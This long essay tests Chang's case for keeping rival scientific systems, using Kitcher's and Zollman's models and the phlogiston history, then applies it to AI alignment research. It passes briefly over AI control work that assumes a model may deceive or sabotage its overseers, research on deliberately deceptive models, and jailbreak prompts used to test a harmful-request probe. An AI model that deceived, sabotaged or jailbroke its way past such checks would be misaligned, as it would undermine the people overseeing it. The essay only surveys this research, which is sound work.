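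Kitcher gives a general formula for this. Suppose that *N* researchers are available and that the chance of success is p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) for the first method and p₂(1 − e^(−kn)) for the second, where *k* measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. The best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

In the example *k* is about 0.223, because e^(−0.223) is 0.8. The formula gives 6.6 people, and the best whole number is 7. Dividing the work makes sense when the workforce is large, when the methods respond quickly to effort, or when neither method is much more promising than the other. With ten researchers, B is worth one person's time if its greatest possible chance of success is above about 8 per cent. With twenty, that threshold falls below 1 per cent, so a large field has reason to support even methods that are quite unlikely to succeed.

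The last column of the table differs only in assuming that a programme produces nothing until six people work on it, perhaps because they must build equipment and check one another's results. Ten researchers cannot staff both programmes, so every split does worse than putting all ten on A. With twelve researchers, splitting becomes the better choice, since six on each programme would give 0.66, against 0.56 for all twelve on A.

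Kitcher reaches a similar result with a smoother curve, where the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as more people work on a method. The community should divide if a method can reach its full potential with less than half the workforce, but everyone should work on the better method if reaching that potential would take the whole workforce or more.

Chang's advice is therefore sound for some fields and harmful for others, depending on how many people a system needs. Priestley did a great deal with little help, so in his day one person could usefully work on an unpopular theory. But Chang wants whole systems of practice, with their own students and instruments, which take more than a single dissenter to maintain.

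### Why anyone would work on the less promising idea

Kitcher also suggests that ambition might help a community reach a good division when nobody is in charge. Suppose whoever succeeds wins a prize, and everyone working on the successful programme has an equal chance of being that person. With all ten researchers on A, each has about a 5.4 per cent chance of the prize. One who moves to B has a 6 per cent chance, so somebody will move. A second researcher would have a 5.4 per cent chance on B but 5.8 per cent on A, and so stays. Self-interest therefore leads one researcher to work on B, which gives the community a 58 per cent chance of success. That is better than if everyone stayed on A, but worse than the best division.

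Ambition does not help when a programme needs six people, because someone who moves alone achieves nothing. Kitcher proposes that the head of a laboratory could move and take the students along, but even this would not work in the example with twelve researchers. Six people who moved to B together would each have a 3.7 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 4.7 per cent if they had all stayed on A. The field would gain from the move, but someone would have to pay them to make it. This is a good reason for the "active" part of Chang's pluralism, since tolerating B would not be enough.

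Stubbornness can have the same effect as ambition. Kitcher's example is the geologist Alexander du Toit. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents, but du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift. His case supports holdouts better than Priestley's does, because geologists later accepted that continents move.

When it comes to rival theories, Kitcher compares the value of betting on one with the value of testing both. Let q₁ be the probability of the better-supported theory and q₂ that of its rival, with the two adding up to 1. If everyone works on the better theory, the community gains an amount u₁ if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false. If the community works on both, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, provided that the true theory overcomes its problems, which has probability *p*. If there are enough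 people to give both theories a full chance, dividing the work is better when

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If *p* is 0.7 and u₂ is four-fifths of u₁, scientists should divide the work until the better theory's probability reaches 78 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how chemists could have been right to pursue both theories in 1784 and to put most of their effort into oxygen by 1791.

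Kitcher's argument supports Chang's advice to hedge but not his wish to keep several systems permanently. Kitcher assumes that the community wants everyone to end up accepting the true theory, and he treats rivals as useful as a means to that end. To justify keeping several systems permanently, Chang needs his other argument, that people want different things from a science. Kitcher recognises that scientists may have different goals, but he leaves this out of his calculations to keep them simple.

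### When everyone hears the same news

Scientists can also abandon a good idea because one misleading result reaches all of them. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent American doctor, reported finding no bacteria living in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers stopped considering bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for discovering that it is the main cause of ulcers.

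The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied mistakes of this kind in computer simulations published in 2007 and 2010. Ten doctors, for example, might have an old drug that works 50 per cent of the time and a new one that works 50.1 per cent of the time. They know how good the old drug is but not the new one. Each doctor starts with a random opinion and prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better. After each round she uses her own results and those of her contacts to update her opinion by Bayes's rule. If a run of bad luck turns all the doctors against the new drug, they stop prescribing it and so can't discover their mistake.

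Zollman found that this happened more often when every doctor saw all the results than when doctors formed a ring and each heard from only two neighbours. In the ring, fewer doctors saw the unlucky results at once, so somebody usually kept testing the new drug. Strong initial opinions gave similar protection. But when doctors had both strong opinions and few contacts, they did not come to agree on the better drug. Zollman concluded that a field needs *transient* diversity, which lasts long enough for people to test the options and then ends.

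Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings, running each at least 10,000 times (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 per cent when the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time, and vanished once it worked 52.5 per cent of the time. Larger groups also gained little from having fewer contacts. When 100 doctors compared the original two drugs, the fully connected group found the better one in 99.12 per cent of runs, and the ring found it in all of them. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

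Having fewer contacts therefore helps only with hard problems, where there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, or the options are almost equally good. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies. Some researchers can go on testing an unpopular option, or the field can demand more data before accepting or rejecting a theory. Neither remedy requires anyone to ignore good evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues still think some temporary diversity is necessary, since it was necessary in all the models they discuss.

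Two related studies are consistent with this. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) replaced the fixed ring with records of changing contacts between real people. The group could still reach the right answer, but it did so less often than groups on most of the artificial networks, and when it failed, it usually did not agree at all. Only the fully connected comparison group ever agreed on a wrong answer, in a few runs on the harder problems. In *Better than Best*, simulated researchers looked for good solutions to a complicated problem and could copy one another. Groups that always copied the best available solution could get stuck with a mediocre one, while those that copied any better solution kept more variety for a time and did better in the end.

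European chemistry in the early 1780s met some of the conditions for Zollman's effect, since there were few chemists and little data. But a doctor who stops prescribing a drug learns nothing more about it herself, whereas a chemist who rejected phlogiston still produced evidence about it. For example, Hermbstädt and his opponents heated the same calx, and each could use the other's results. Chemists were therefore less likely than Zollman's doctors to stay wrong about what calxes are made of. They were more likely to neglect the question of why metals are alike, because few people worked on it after the phlogistonists had gone.

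### One theory for each specialty

In *Reassessing Kuhn's Theoretical Monism*, Wray (2021) argues that Chang and other pluralists are "overcorrecting". He defends Kuhn's view that in normal periods the members of a scientific specialty share one theory, and that this makes them efficient. This seems plausible, since people who agree on the basics do not have to defend them in every paper. They can build directly on one another's results and teach students from the same examples.

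Wray thinks that Kuhn's monism allows several kinds of pluralism and even depends on them, and he does not want all of science to share one theory. So in some cases he and Chang may disagree only about terminology. For example, after the 1860s, structural chemists and physical chemists used different ideas to study different problems. A follower of Kuhn can call these two specialties with one theory each, while Chang calls them a field with several systems.

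The two positions conflict when two groups work on the same problem, as electrochemists did for most of the nineteenth century. Wray's argument implies that they would have worked more efficiently with a single theory. But that would have helped only if they had picked a reasonably good theory, and before 1880 they might have picked Grotthuss's chain theory. His argument is more convincing for small specialties. If a specialty has only ten or twenty people, splitting into two schools may leave neither with enough members to do anything difficult.

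### What a second system costs

Supporting B takes people away from A. In the invented example, moving three researchers to B lowers A's chance of success from 54 to 47 per cent, and if A is the right programme, the three achieve nothing. Someone also has to teach both programmes and explain each group's results to the other. If this work took up two of the ten researchers, the remaining eight could still reach a 55 per cent chance of success by dividing their efforts. If it took up three, the remaining seven could reach only 51 per cent, and the field would do better with all ten on A.

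Scientists also cannot easily switch systems. Kitcher mentions that the need to retrain may stop them from spreading themselves sensibly across fields, and the same must be true to some extent of systems within a field. A chemist who has spent ten years learning one system cannot quickly move to another when the probabilities change.

Gordin applies the point about resources to phlogiston. He objects that Chang describes what chemists might have discovered by keeping it, but not what they might have failed to discover while their resources went to it. Perhaps physicists would have reached the idea of entropy later, or nobody would have developed spectral analysis, which identifies substances by the light they give off. Gordin admits that nobody can know this, but the same is true of the discoveries Chang imagines, so Chang cannot count the possible gains without also counting the possible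 losses.

Gordin is also uneasy about how prescriptive Chang has become. He worries mainly about historians. He thinks Chang's arguments could reduce the variety of approaches in the history and philosophy of science, and that anyone who judges past chemists will end up judging them by present-day science. The worry partly carries over to advice for working scientists, who do not know how their own disputes will end. Chang has a good reply at least when he defends keeping rival systems as a hedge, since people hedge because they do not know the outcome.

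A field can also take too long to agree. According to *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, the mechanisms that keep several approaches going can do harm by delaying scientists' acceptance of a theory that works. In the ulcer case, doctors gave up the bacterial theory too soon, but once the evidence for it was strong, every doctor who held out for the older theory left patients without a cure.

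Veigl tests Chang's advice on another discarded idea, Lamarck's view that animals can pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Biologists have since found that some changes in how genes are used can be inherited, even when the genes themselves don't change. Veigl regards this as Lamarckian, but she argues that biologists were not justified in adopting Lamarckian positions until very recently. If she is right, an idea can turn out to be partly true after more than a century without having deserved acceptance in the meantime. Whether it deserved some research is a separate question, though keeping that research going would have meant funding it for a hundred years.

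### Chang's reply to Kuhn

In *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*, Chang (2024) answers the argument about efficiency, though he does not mention Wray. He says that a pluralist field can contain monist groups. Each group can teach one theory, ignore the others and get on with its work, as Kuhn wanted. For this it needs "protection and autonomy, not dominance over a whole field of science". Chang cannot see why Kuhn also insisted that one group should have the whole field to itself.

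This answers part of Wray's case. Agreement within a group brings most of the benefits of efficiency, even when there are other groups. But each group still has to be large enough, and a field that divides its researchers may end up with two efficient groups that are both too small.

Chang also argues that Kuhn's own account of science requires rivals. A new paradigm can replace an old one only if somebody was developing it while the old one was still dominant. Feyerabend made this objection in a 1970 paper. In letters to Kuhn in the early 1960s, he had already argued that scientists often need a second theory to notice what is wrong with the first. His example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. He claimed that physicists would not have seen the jiggling as a problem for thermodynamics if others had not developed the kinetic theory, which explains heat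 by the motion of molecules and made predictions about the jiggling. Chang thinks the history is open to dispute but the general point is plausible.

This argument is plausible, and it supports keeping an improbable rival better than the hedging argument does, because even a false theory can suggest a useful test. But it does not show that the rival needs to be a complete system of practice. A few people working out an alternative's consequences may be enough.

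Groups that ignore one another will also miss the benefits of interaction. Chang considers interactive pluralism the higher form, and says it requires each system to keep its autonomy but scientists to give up dogmatic monism. They may believe that their own system is superior as long as they still think the others are worth dealing with. They therefore have to concentrate on their own system enough to work efficiently while staying willing to learn from people they think are wrong. Some scientists manage this, as Lavoisier did when he borrowed Priestley's and Cavendish's results. But the more time a group spends on its rivals' work, the less it gains from the narrow focus that Kuhn and Wray recommend.

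Chang's only answer to who should pay is that people know how to share out resources "imperfectly yet reasonably, in a democracy with competing interests". But a democracy usually gives more to those with more supporters. If French chemists had voted in 1800 on how to spend their money, phlogiston would have received almost nothing. To protect a system like that, Chang would need a rule that reserves a share for minorities, and a way to decide how large the share should be and when a minority has had enough time.

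## Who has used this history to argue about AI alignment research?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Been Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, describes its technical side as how to encode human values in a system and its normative side as which values to encode.

Alignment researchers disagree about basic concepts, partly because many are preparing for systems that don't exist yet. Even the boundaries of the wider field, AI safety, are disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that researchers have no good reason to treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal, since these also concern harm from AI systems. Some say the field is confused about agency, roughly the capacity to pursue goals. *We are confused about agency* replies that researchers are confused only about certain aspects of it and should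 specify which.

Some of the field's words also carry assumptions, as "dephlogisticated air" did. In one common training method, programmers adjust a system according to a number they call its reward. The word suggests that the system wants the reward, which *Dreams of AI alignment* calls probably false.

People even disagree about what the alignment problem is. A commenter on *AI Alignment, Philosophical Pluralism, and the Relevance of Non-Western Philosophy* agrees that if the task is to give an AI the right idea of the good, the field is parochial and would benefit from plurality. But the commenter thinks researchers need only a general method for making an AI pursue a particular task, which does not require defining the good.

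A few people have drawn on the history of chemistry to suggest how AI alignment research, a divided field, should proceed. Most of their writings are posts on discussion sites, and they contain arguments rather than findings. The one practical trial involved five people.

### Shimi's four levels

Adam Shimi has used Chang's work the most. In 2022, at the London alignment company Conjecture, he led a team that studied how researchers come to know things. In *Levels of Pluralism* (2022), he distinguishes four places where a field could have variety.

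| Level | What varies | Shimi's example | When he expects variety to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | The methods of one researcher or tradition | Archaeologists reconstructing a Maya sacrifice | The evidence is thinly scattered |
| Approach | The ways of attacking one version of a problem | Theories of electrolysis | There is evidence to find in more than one place |
| Operationalization | The ways of making a problem concrete | Systems of atomic chemistry | Several versions are reasonably productive |
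| Problem | The problem itself | None found | Evidence about another problem bears on the original one |

The Maya example comes from the philosopher Adrian Currie. No single method would have been enough to work out how two men died in a fire pit at Tikal, so archaeologists combined evidence from the men's burnt bones, chemical traces of where they had lived, missionaries' reports, oral stories, buildings and images.

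An operationalization is a set of choices that turns a vague problem into one people can work on. Nineteenth-century chemists could not observe atoms, so some studied them through combining weights and others through volumes of gas. Shimi's examples from alignment are "prosaic" alignment, which assumes developers will build advanced AI with roughly current methods, and "brain-like" alignment, which assumes advanced AI will work somewhat like a brain. People easily forget such choices once they have made them, and Shimi thinks working on several operationalizations at once makes the assumptions easier to notice.

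On electrolysis, he quotes Chang's explanation of what Arrhenius owed to his predecessors. Berzelius had supplied the idea of charged ions, and Clausius the idea that particles separate spontaneously. Faraday had weakened the assumption that electrical attraction and repulsion explained everything. Chang concludes that Arrhenius could not have reached his theory in the same way if one of the three systems had held a monopoly. This is better evidence for pluralism than the fact that electrochemistry flourished during the dispute, because it identifies what each system contributed, though it doesn't show that the ideas had to come from separate schools.

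Shimi also gives examples of research that succeeded with little variety in its methods. Physicists achieved a great deal with Newton's mechanics alone, and linguists used a single method to reconstruct features of lost languages. He notes that more methods might still have helped Einstein, who succeeded with few. The same caution applies to Shimi's examples in favor of variety, since chemists might have agreed on H₂O sooner with fewer systems.

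He expects pluralism to be most useful at the two middle levels, approach and operationalization. He is wary of variety in the problem itself, because researchers with a choice of problems will drift towards the easier ones. That may be fine for general knowledge, he says, but people in alignment "actually have to solve the problem".

This is a large departure from Chang, whose best reason for keeping rivals permanently was that people want different things from a science. Shimi holds the aim fixed, so his argument mainly supports variety until somebody finds a solution, which is closer to Kitcher's position. In *No one size fit all epistemic strategy*, he also criticises Popper, Kuhn and even Feyerabend for looking for a few rules of method that apply to every science. Chang's advice to cultivate several systems in any field is such a rule, whereas Shimi's depends on where the evidence lies.

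But researchers often learn where the evidence lies only by looking for it. Chemists in 1820 could not have known which of their systems would help to settle the formula of water. Shimi also deliberately sets aside whether a field has enough people and whether researchers can cope with several approaches. These factors can reverse the answer, as they do when a programme needs six people to produce anything. He says that he is not yet arguing for pluralism, and that applying his model to alignment would be a "massive" next step.

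### What Shimi learned from phlogiston

Shimi's case for variety in alignment relies on Chang's chapters about electrolysis and atoms, so it doesn't depend on Chang being right about phlogiston. Shimi discusses phlogiston in a separate post on LessWrong, a site where many alignment researchers publish. Readers there knew phlogiston as a standard example of an empty explanation. The LessWrong Wiki's *Phlogiston* mocks eighteenth-century chemists for answering every question about fire with only the word "phlogiston".

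Shimi retells the story as a warning to innovators, without mentioning AI. He says Lavoisier's side had the better way of modelling substances, because chemists could investigate and revise a list of components but could not analyse phlogiston any further. He also says Lavoisier's followers discarded the phlogiston theory's insights into metals and energy, and used propaganda to stop anyone from reviving them. Shimi thinks this delayed chemists' understanding of energy and electrons by decades. He concludes that people who replace an old theory should integrate its insights into the new one.

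Chang goes further than Shimi in thinking that some chemists should have gone on practising phlogiston chemistry. Shimi thinks phlogiston's insights obviously belonged inside Lavoisier's model, which would have left chemists with one improved theory. Shimi also gives propaganda a larger role than Chang, who thinks the long rise of compositionism did more to keep phlogiston from returning. And Shimi blames popular histories for the usual story of Lavoisier's victory, whereas Chang finds that professional historians hold much the same view.

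One commenter asked whether phlogiston theorists got any empirical question right that the chemistry of composition did not. Shimi offered two candidates from Chang's book, the shared properties of metals and the energy stored in fuel. He also quoted Chang's speculation that the concept of phlogiston would eventually have split in two, one part leading to the conservation of energy and the other to the electron.

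The commenter was not persuaded by the phlogiston account of metals, because "Metals are calxes with the oxygen removed" seemed to explain them just as well. A chemist could not use either account to work out which alloys were possible, what colour a metal would burn, or why charcoal reduces iron ore but not aluminium ore. On this view, phlogistonists had only postulated a substance that matched whatever they observed.

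The commenter is largely right about metals. Sulphur is a counterexample to both explanations. Scheele's account of chlorine would have been a better answer to the original question.

Another commenter asked for evidence that Lavoisier's theory had held chemistry back for decades, since chemists had made great progress by experiment without a deep theory of reactions. In the thread, Shimi offers only Chang's speculation, which does not provide that evidence.

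### An attempt to produce new frameworks

Shimi also tried to create variety in alignment research. In 2022 he ran Refine, a three-month programme for people who wanted to develop their own frameworks (the concepts, methods and aims that guide a research group). Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues that no existing approach seemed likely to solve the whole problem, and that the history of science suggested answers to hard questions often come from combining many partial attempts. A footnote cites Chang's chapters on electrolysis and atoms.

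Shimi thought the usual training worked against this. Newcomers learned from established researchers and absorbed their assumptions about what the problem was. Others stayed away because they wrongly believed they had to know all the literature or be experts in mathematics or machine learning. Those who worked alone got almost no feedback.

The Long-Term Future Fund paid for Refine, which took five participants. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and what makes alignment hard, then ten weeks developing ideas. Each participant would propose an idea and discuss its assumptions, strengths and limits with Shimi. They developed the idea further if it seemed worth extending, and otherwise wrote up what they had learned and tried another. Shimi was a generalist mentor, so that nobody had to work within a specialist's framework. LessWrong's *Refine*, a list of the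 resulting posts, includes one about treating AI safety as an ordinary problem of engineering safety.

The design exposed participants to existing frameworks. Before the programme, they read posts by five established researchers, including John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, who had also agreed to help judge the results. A fund that relies on leading experts to assess their rivals has the same problem. But it is hard to see who else could have judged whether an idea was both new and relevant.

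Shimi published his assessment that November, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). He had wanted participants to leave with radically different research agendas, and by that standard he scored the programme "0/5". Two were pursuing their own ideas that were not radically different from established ones, and a third was still working on one. The fourth had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more first. The participants had published about 25 posts, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

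He blamed the result partly on recruitment. None of the participants was British or American, but he had advertised on sites that people interested in alignment already read, so he could not have expected to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for readiness for independent research, and made participants look for flaws in existing models of alignment much earlier.

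Shimi then questioned the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. He thought that might be sensible if there were plenty of time, but he preferred to work on the question himself. He planned no second cohort. He praised SERI MATS, a programme that places newcomers with established researchers, although in July he had criticised that model for passing on the established researchers' assumptions.

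Refine is weak evidence on whether Chang is right. Five people had three months, there was no comparison group, and Shimi judged them a few weeks after they finished. Chang also mainly asks scientists to maintain systems that already have methods and some successes, which is easier than inventing new ones. Still, the result suggests that a short course is a poor way to produce a new framework, at least for people recruited from within the field. Others have since tried something similar. *AFFINE: a retrospective* describes a retreat where participants taught one another and looked for new ways to frame the problem.

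### Alchemy and normal science

Other writers use the history of chemistry to argue that alignment needs more unity. A short Effective Altruism Forum post, which its author calls "quick and dirty", responds to Shimi's comparison of alignment with archaeology. The author objects that archaeologists agree on how to study their subject, and thinks alignment is more like alchemy. Alchemists were deeply confused about their methods but shared some aims, such as turning other metals into gold. The author suggests that tracing how alchemy became chemistry might help researchers find "alignment's phlogiston", which would bring them closer to "alignment's oxygen".

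In this comparison, phlogiston is a useful mistake. The implication is that researchers will eventually discard their first good theory of alignment, and that their present concepts may not be even that good. Chang would object to the assumption that oxygen had to replace phlogiston. Klein's work suggests another objection, which is that chemists relied on affinity tables that did not depend on a correct theory of fire. Alignment researchers who wanted to copy chemistry might therefore look first for reliable patterns in how AI systems behave.

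The comparison with alchemy is also awkward because chemists gave up looking for a chemical way to make gold and pursued other aims. Alignment researchers cannot do the same if Shimi is right that they have to solve their original problem.

The same comparison appears in a longer paper on the forum, written for a graduate seminar in the philosophy of science and presented as work in progress. Its author argues that solving alignment requires the field to reach what Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers share a paradigm and work on the puzzles it raises. The author says that in 2022 the field had at least three main directions and no agreement on which was most likely to succeed. It also lacked the journals, conferences and university courses of an established science. A paradigm would help researchers train students, choose which facts to measure and set standards for solutions.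 The author also cites Kuhn's claim that scientists discover quantitative laws only after committing to a theory, because measurements alone do not reveal them.

These are real benefits, but the paper does not show that alignment cannot be solved without them. Atomic chemists agreed on the formula of water after fifty years of working in several systems. Researchers also cannot get a paradigm just by wanting one. As a LessWrong post points out, Kuhn thought paradigms win support by solving problems researchers already consider urgent. Shimi thinks Kuhn's picture is too simple, because researchers in a field often share a firm paradigm for the part they have solved and have competing ideas about the rest.

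A more serious problem is that Kuhn did not think a paradigm had to be true. The author accepts this, and says that on Kuhn's view there is no neutral way to decide which paradigm contains more truth. Kuhn treated phlogiston theory as a paradigm too, so alignment researchers could reach normal science with a theory that was just as wrong. They would have shared standards and well-trained students, but might still build systems that did not do what people intended.

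Chang disagrees with the paper mainly about how much of a field one paradigm should cover, since he would let each group in the field have its own.

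## Should alignment research now keep rival frameworks on purpose?

By late 2025, alignment researchers were pursuing about 70 research agendas, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The field could still lack the variety Chang wants, because he asks for several systems of practice, and many agendas can belong to one system. Nineteenth-century electrochemists, for example, defended different theories of water while doing the same experiments.

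### How many people work on what?

Arb Research counts work as one agenda when the people doing it share methods or aims, or are connected by leaders and collaborators. The 2025 review has about 800 links to papers and posts, up from about 300 in 2024. The reviewers looked harder in 2025, but they also think the field is growing by around 20 per cent a year.

Their figures are rough. They spent about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the topics. One reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* found that the entry on the reader's own group listed three papers under nonexistent titles, although the links led to real work. Arb Research has since corrected the titles.

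The table gives six of the agendas, with Arb Research's estimates of how many full-time researchers each had.

| Agenda | What its researchers do | What they assume | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's behaviour, mostly by further training | Alignment is easier to achieve than dangerous abilities | Over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | Knowing the mechanism lets people predict behaviour in new situations | 100–200 |
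| Control | Design safeguards that get useful work from a model and block sabotage | The model may be working against them | 5–50 |
| Aligning to context | Fit AI to roles in human practices and institutions | Nobody can usefully separate human values from those practices | 5 |
| Brain-like AI safety | Study the brain circuits behind social instincts | Advanced AI will learn somewhat as brains do | 1–5 |
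| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents | One theory can cover both humans and AIs | 3 |

These six come close to being rival frameworks in Chang's sense, because they differ in their methods, research aims and assumptions. So the field contains rivals, but most are tiny.

Nobody seems to know how much money each alignment research agenda receives. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) was meant to help funders see these amounts, but the reviewers found them hard to establish, and the 2025 edition does not collate funding figures.

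Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed a much wider field in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, followed up citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers. The terms in these papers formed four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error under constraints), supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the field needs a "pluralistic conception of AI safety" that does not treat human extinction as its defining concern.

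However, their variety is mostly in the problems they address. A researcher who makes an image classifier robust to noise is not a rival of one who studies whether a chatbot deceives its users. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums, where much of the dispute between frameworks takes place.

### Many projects with the same assumptions

Some of the 70 agendas differ only in technique. In inoculation prompting, researchers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training, so that it does not learn to misbehave more generally. In steering, they change the numbers inside a model while it runs. On the review's website, *Inoculation prompting* (2025) and *Inference-time* (2025) give the same reasons, in almost identical words, for expecting these techniques to help. Both assume that dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment, that it is hard for a model to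 deceive without practice, and that training a model to do what people want will also teach it to avoid what they don't want.

A laboratory that funds both has two projects within one framework, and both may fail if their shared assumptions are wrong. AI control research differs from them much more, because its researchers plan for a model that is trying to deceive them.

The agendas also cluster around certain problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas that might help with specifying human values, but only 6 that might help keep an AI system willing to accept correction or shutdown. These counts are based on the reviewers' guesses about what each agenda would achieve if it succeeded.

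### Google DeepMind tests its favourite method

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, recently had to decide what to do with a method that had disappointed them. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers want to know what these numbers represent, but each one usually responds to several unrelated things.

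A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list, *x*, as a sum of ingredients:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is an ingredient, represented by a fixed list of numbers, each *f* is the amount of that ingredient present, and *b* is a constant. Training penalizes the network for copying *x* inaccurately and for using many ingredients at once, so it learns to rebuild each *x* from a few ingredients chosen from a very large set, about 131,000 in some of Google DeepMind's versions. Researchers hope that each ingredient, which they call a latent, will correspond to one concept that people can understand.

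In a 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale these autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science. That year the team also published an improved version in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues. Seven of the paper's eight authors later helped write the March 2025 post in which the team lowered the method's priority.

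In that post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against. They therefore tested whether autoencoders helped with a practical task, recognising harmful user requests. The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples.

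The team used 4,046 requests for training and 3,850 of a different kind for the final test. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, wording meant to get past a model's safeguards. The final test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Other requests only looked harmful, such as one that asked the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The ordinary linear probe did better on the new kinds of request than probes built from a few latents. The team had expected the reverse, thinking that the latter would ignore accidental features of the training examples. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new requests, where 1 means that it ranked every harmful request above every harmless one. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training examples. Probes using about twenty latents fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoders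 further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Another test suggests that this happened because the autoencoder was losing information the probe needed. When the team gave a linear probe the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the originals, the probe's score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of request. On new kinds it fell by about 0.05, or 0.04 with the further-trained version.

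The latents did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the latents that best separated the two sets of training requests seemed to detect question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. Removing such clues also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

### Was one disappointing task enough?

Smith and colleagues say their own result would not have been enough to make them change direction. They also relied on negative results from other groups. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), for example, found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say they were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared when they looked hard for a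 strong method to compare with.

Two of the paper's five authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also helped write the DeepMind post, so this was not fully independent confirmation. It is still good evidence, because the authors wanted autoencoders to win. They also point out that each earlier success came from studying a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour, and that surprisingly few people had published failures.

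The DeepMind team thought the field was "somewhat over invested" in autoencoders, but it did not say that everyone should stop working on them. The team would turn to other work, such as studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. It said it might return to autoencoders if it found an important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the method's main faults.

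Arb Research estimated that 50 to 100 full-time researchers were still working on this and related methods in 2025, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic. The review lists 44 outputs, more than for any other agenda except attacks on models. They include new versions of the method, proposals for better tests, and criticisms. Nanda and others meanwhile argued for a different approach, which Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes as using lightweight tools on concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model.

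Chang's norm would have required little more than this. He asks the community to maintain several systems, so one team may stop working on one if other capable people continue. The team's conditions for returning are close to what he means by watching a theory for "signs of life".

His advice would have made more difference a year earlier, when DeepMind's team and much of the interpretability community were working hard on autoencoders. Linear probes were older and needed less compute, yet the team was surprised by how well they worked. If a funder had created the kind of competition Chang values by paying a few people in 2024 to make simple methods as good as possible, the field might have learned sooner how much autoencoders added.

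Autoencoders and linear probes probably aren't two separate frameworks, though. Both treat a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the same team used both in a single project. A real rival would question that shared approach. Arb Research lists one, High-Actuation Spaces, which has between one and ten people. Its researchers argue that probes and steering won't carry over if future AI runs on a different kind of machinery.

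Researchers had different hopes for the two methods. Some wanted autoencoders to find a model's true concepts, and a practical test does not settle whether they can. In this respect autoencoders resemble phlogiston, which explained why metals are alike even if it explained weights poorly. But the DeepMind team thought autoencoders were also "far from achieving" the aim of finding true concepts, and was unsure whether such concepts exist.

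### Less time than the chemists had

Chemists took fifty years to agree on the formula of water, and the delay caused no disaster. Alignment researchers may have much less time. Arb Research collected predictions by leaders of large AI companies of when AI would do all of AI research and development, and the dates ranged from mid-2027 to 2035. Company leaders have commercial reasons to sound confident, but even 2035 would be too soon to settle a fifty-year dispute.

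A deadline weakens the case for slow frameworks but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a mathematical theory of agents has a 10 per cent chance of success if its researchers get fifteen years, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they will get that long. Its overall chance is then 3 per cent. In Kitcher's example, a field of twenty people had reason to put one person on a programme with even a 1 per cent chance. A framework that needs a large team before it produces anything is harder to justify, since recruiting may take up most of the available time.

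The other benefits Chang describes depend more on having time. Lavoisier could borrow from Priestley within months, but Arrhenius drew on ideas that rival electrochemists had taken decades to develop. Keeping a failed system as a reminder of a neglected aim also makes sense only if somebody will have time to return to it.

Yet a deadline also makes early agreement on the wrong framework more harmful, because there may be less time to correct the mistake. Chemists who had wrongly dropped phlogiston could have taken it up again ten years later.

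### Who can afford an experiment?

The resources needed to keep a rival framework alive depend on what its researchers do. Priestley needed a lens, a jar and some red lead to challenge Lavoisier. The three people on the learning-theoretic agenda mainly need salaries. Outsiders who want to reverse-engineer one of the most capable AI models need access to its weights, the numbers set in training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep these private, so the researchers need a company's permission.

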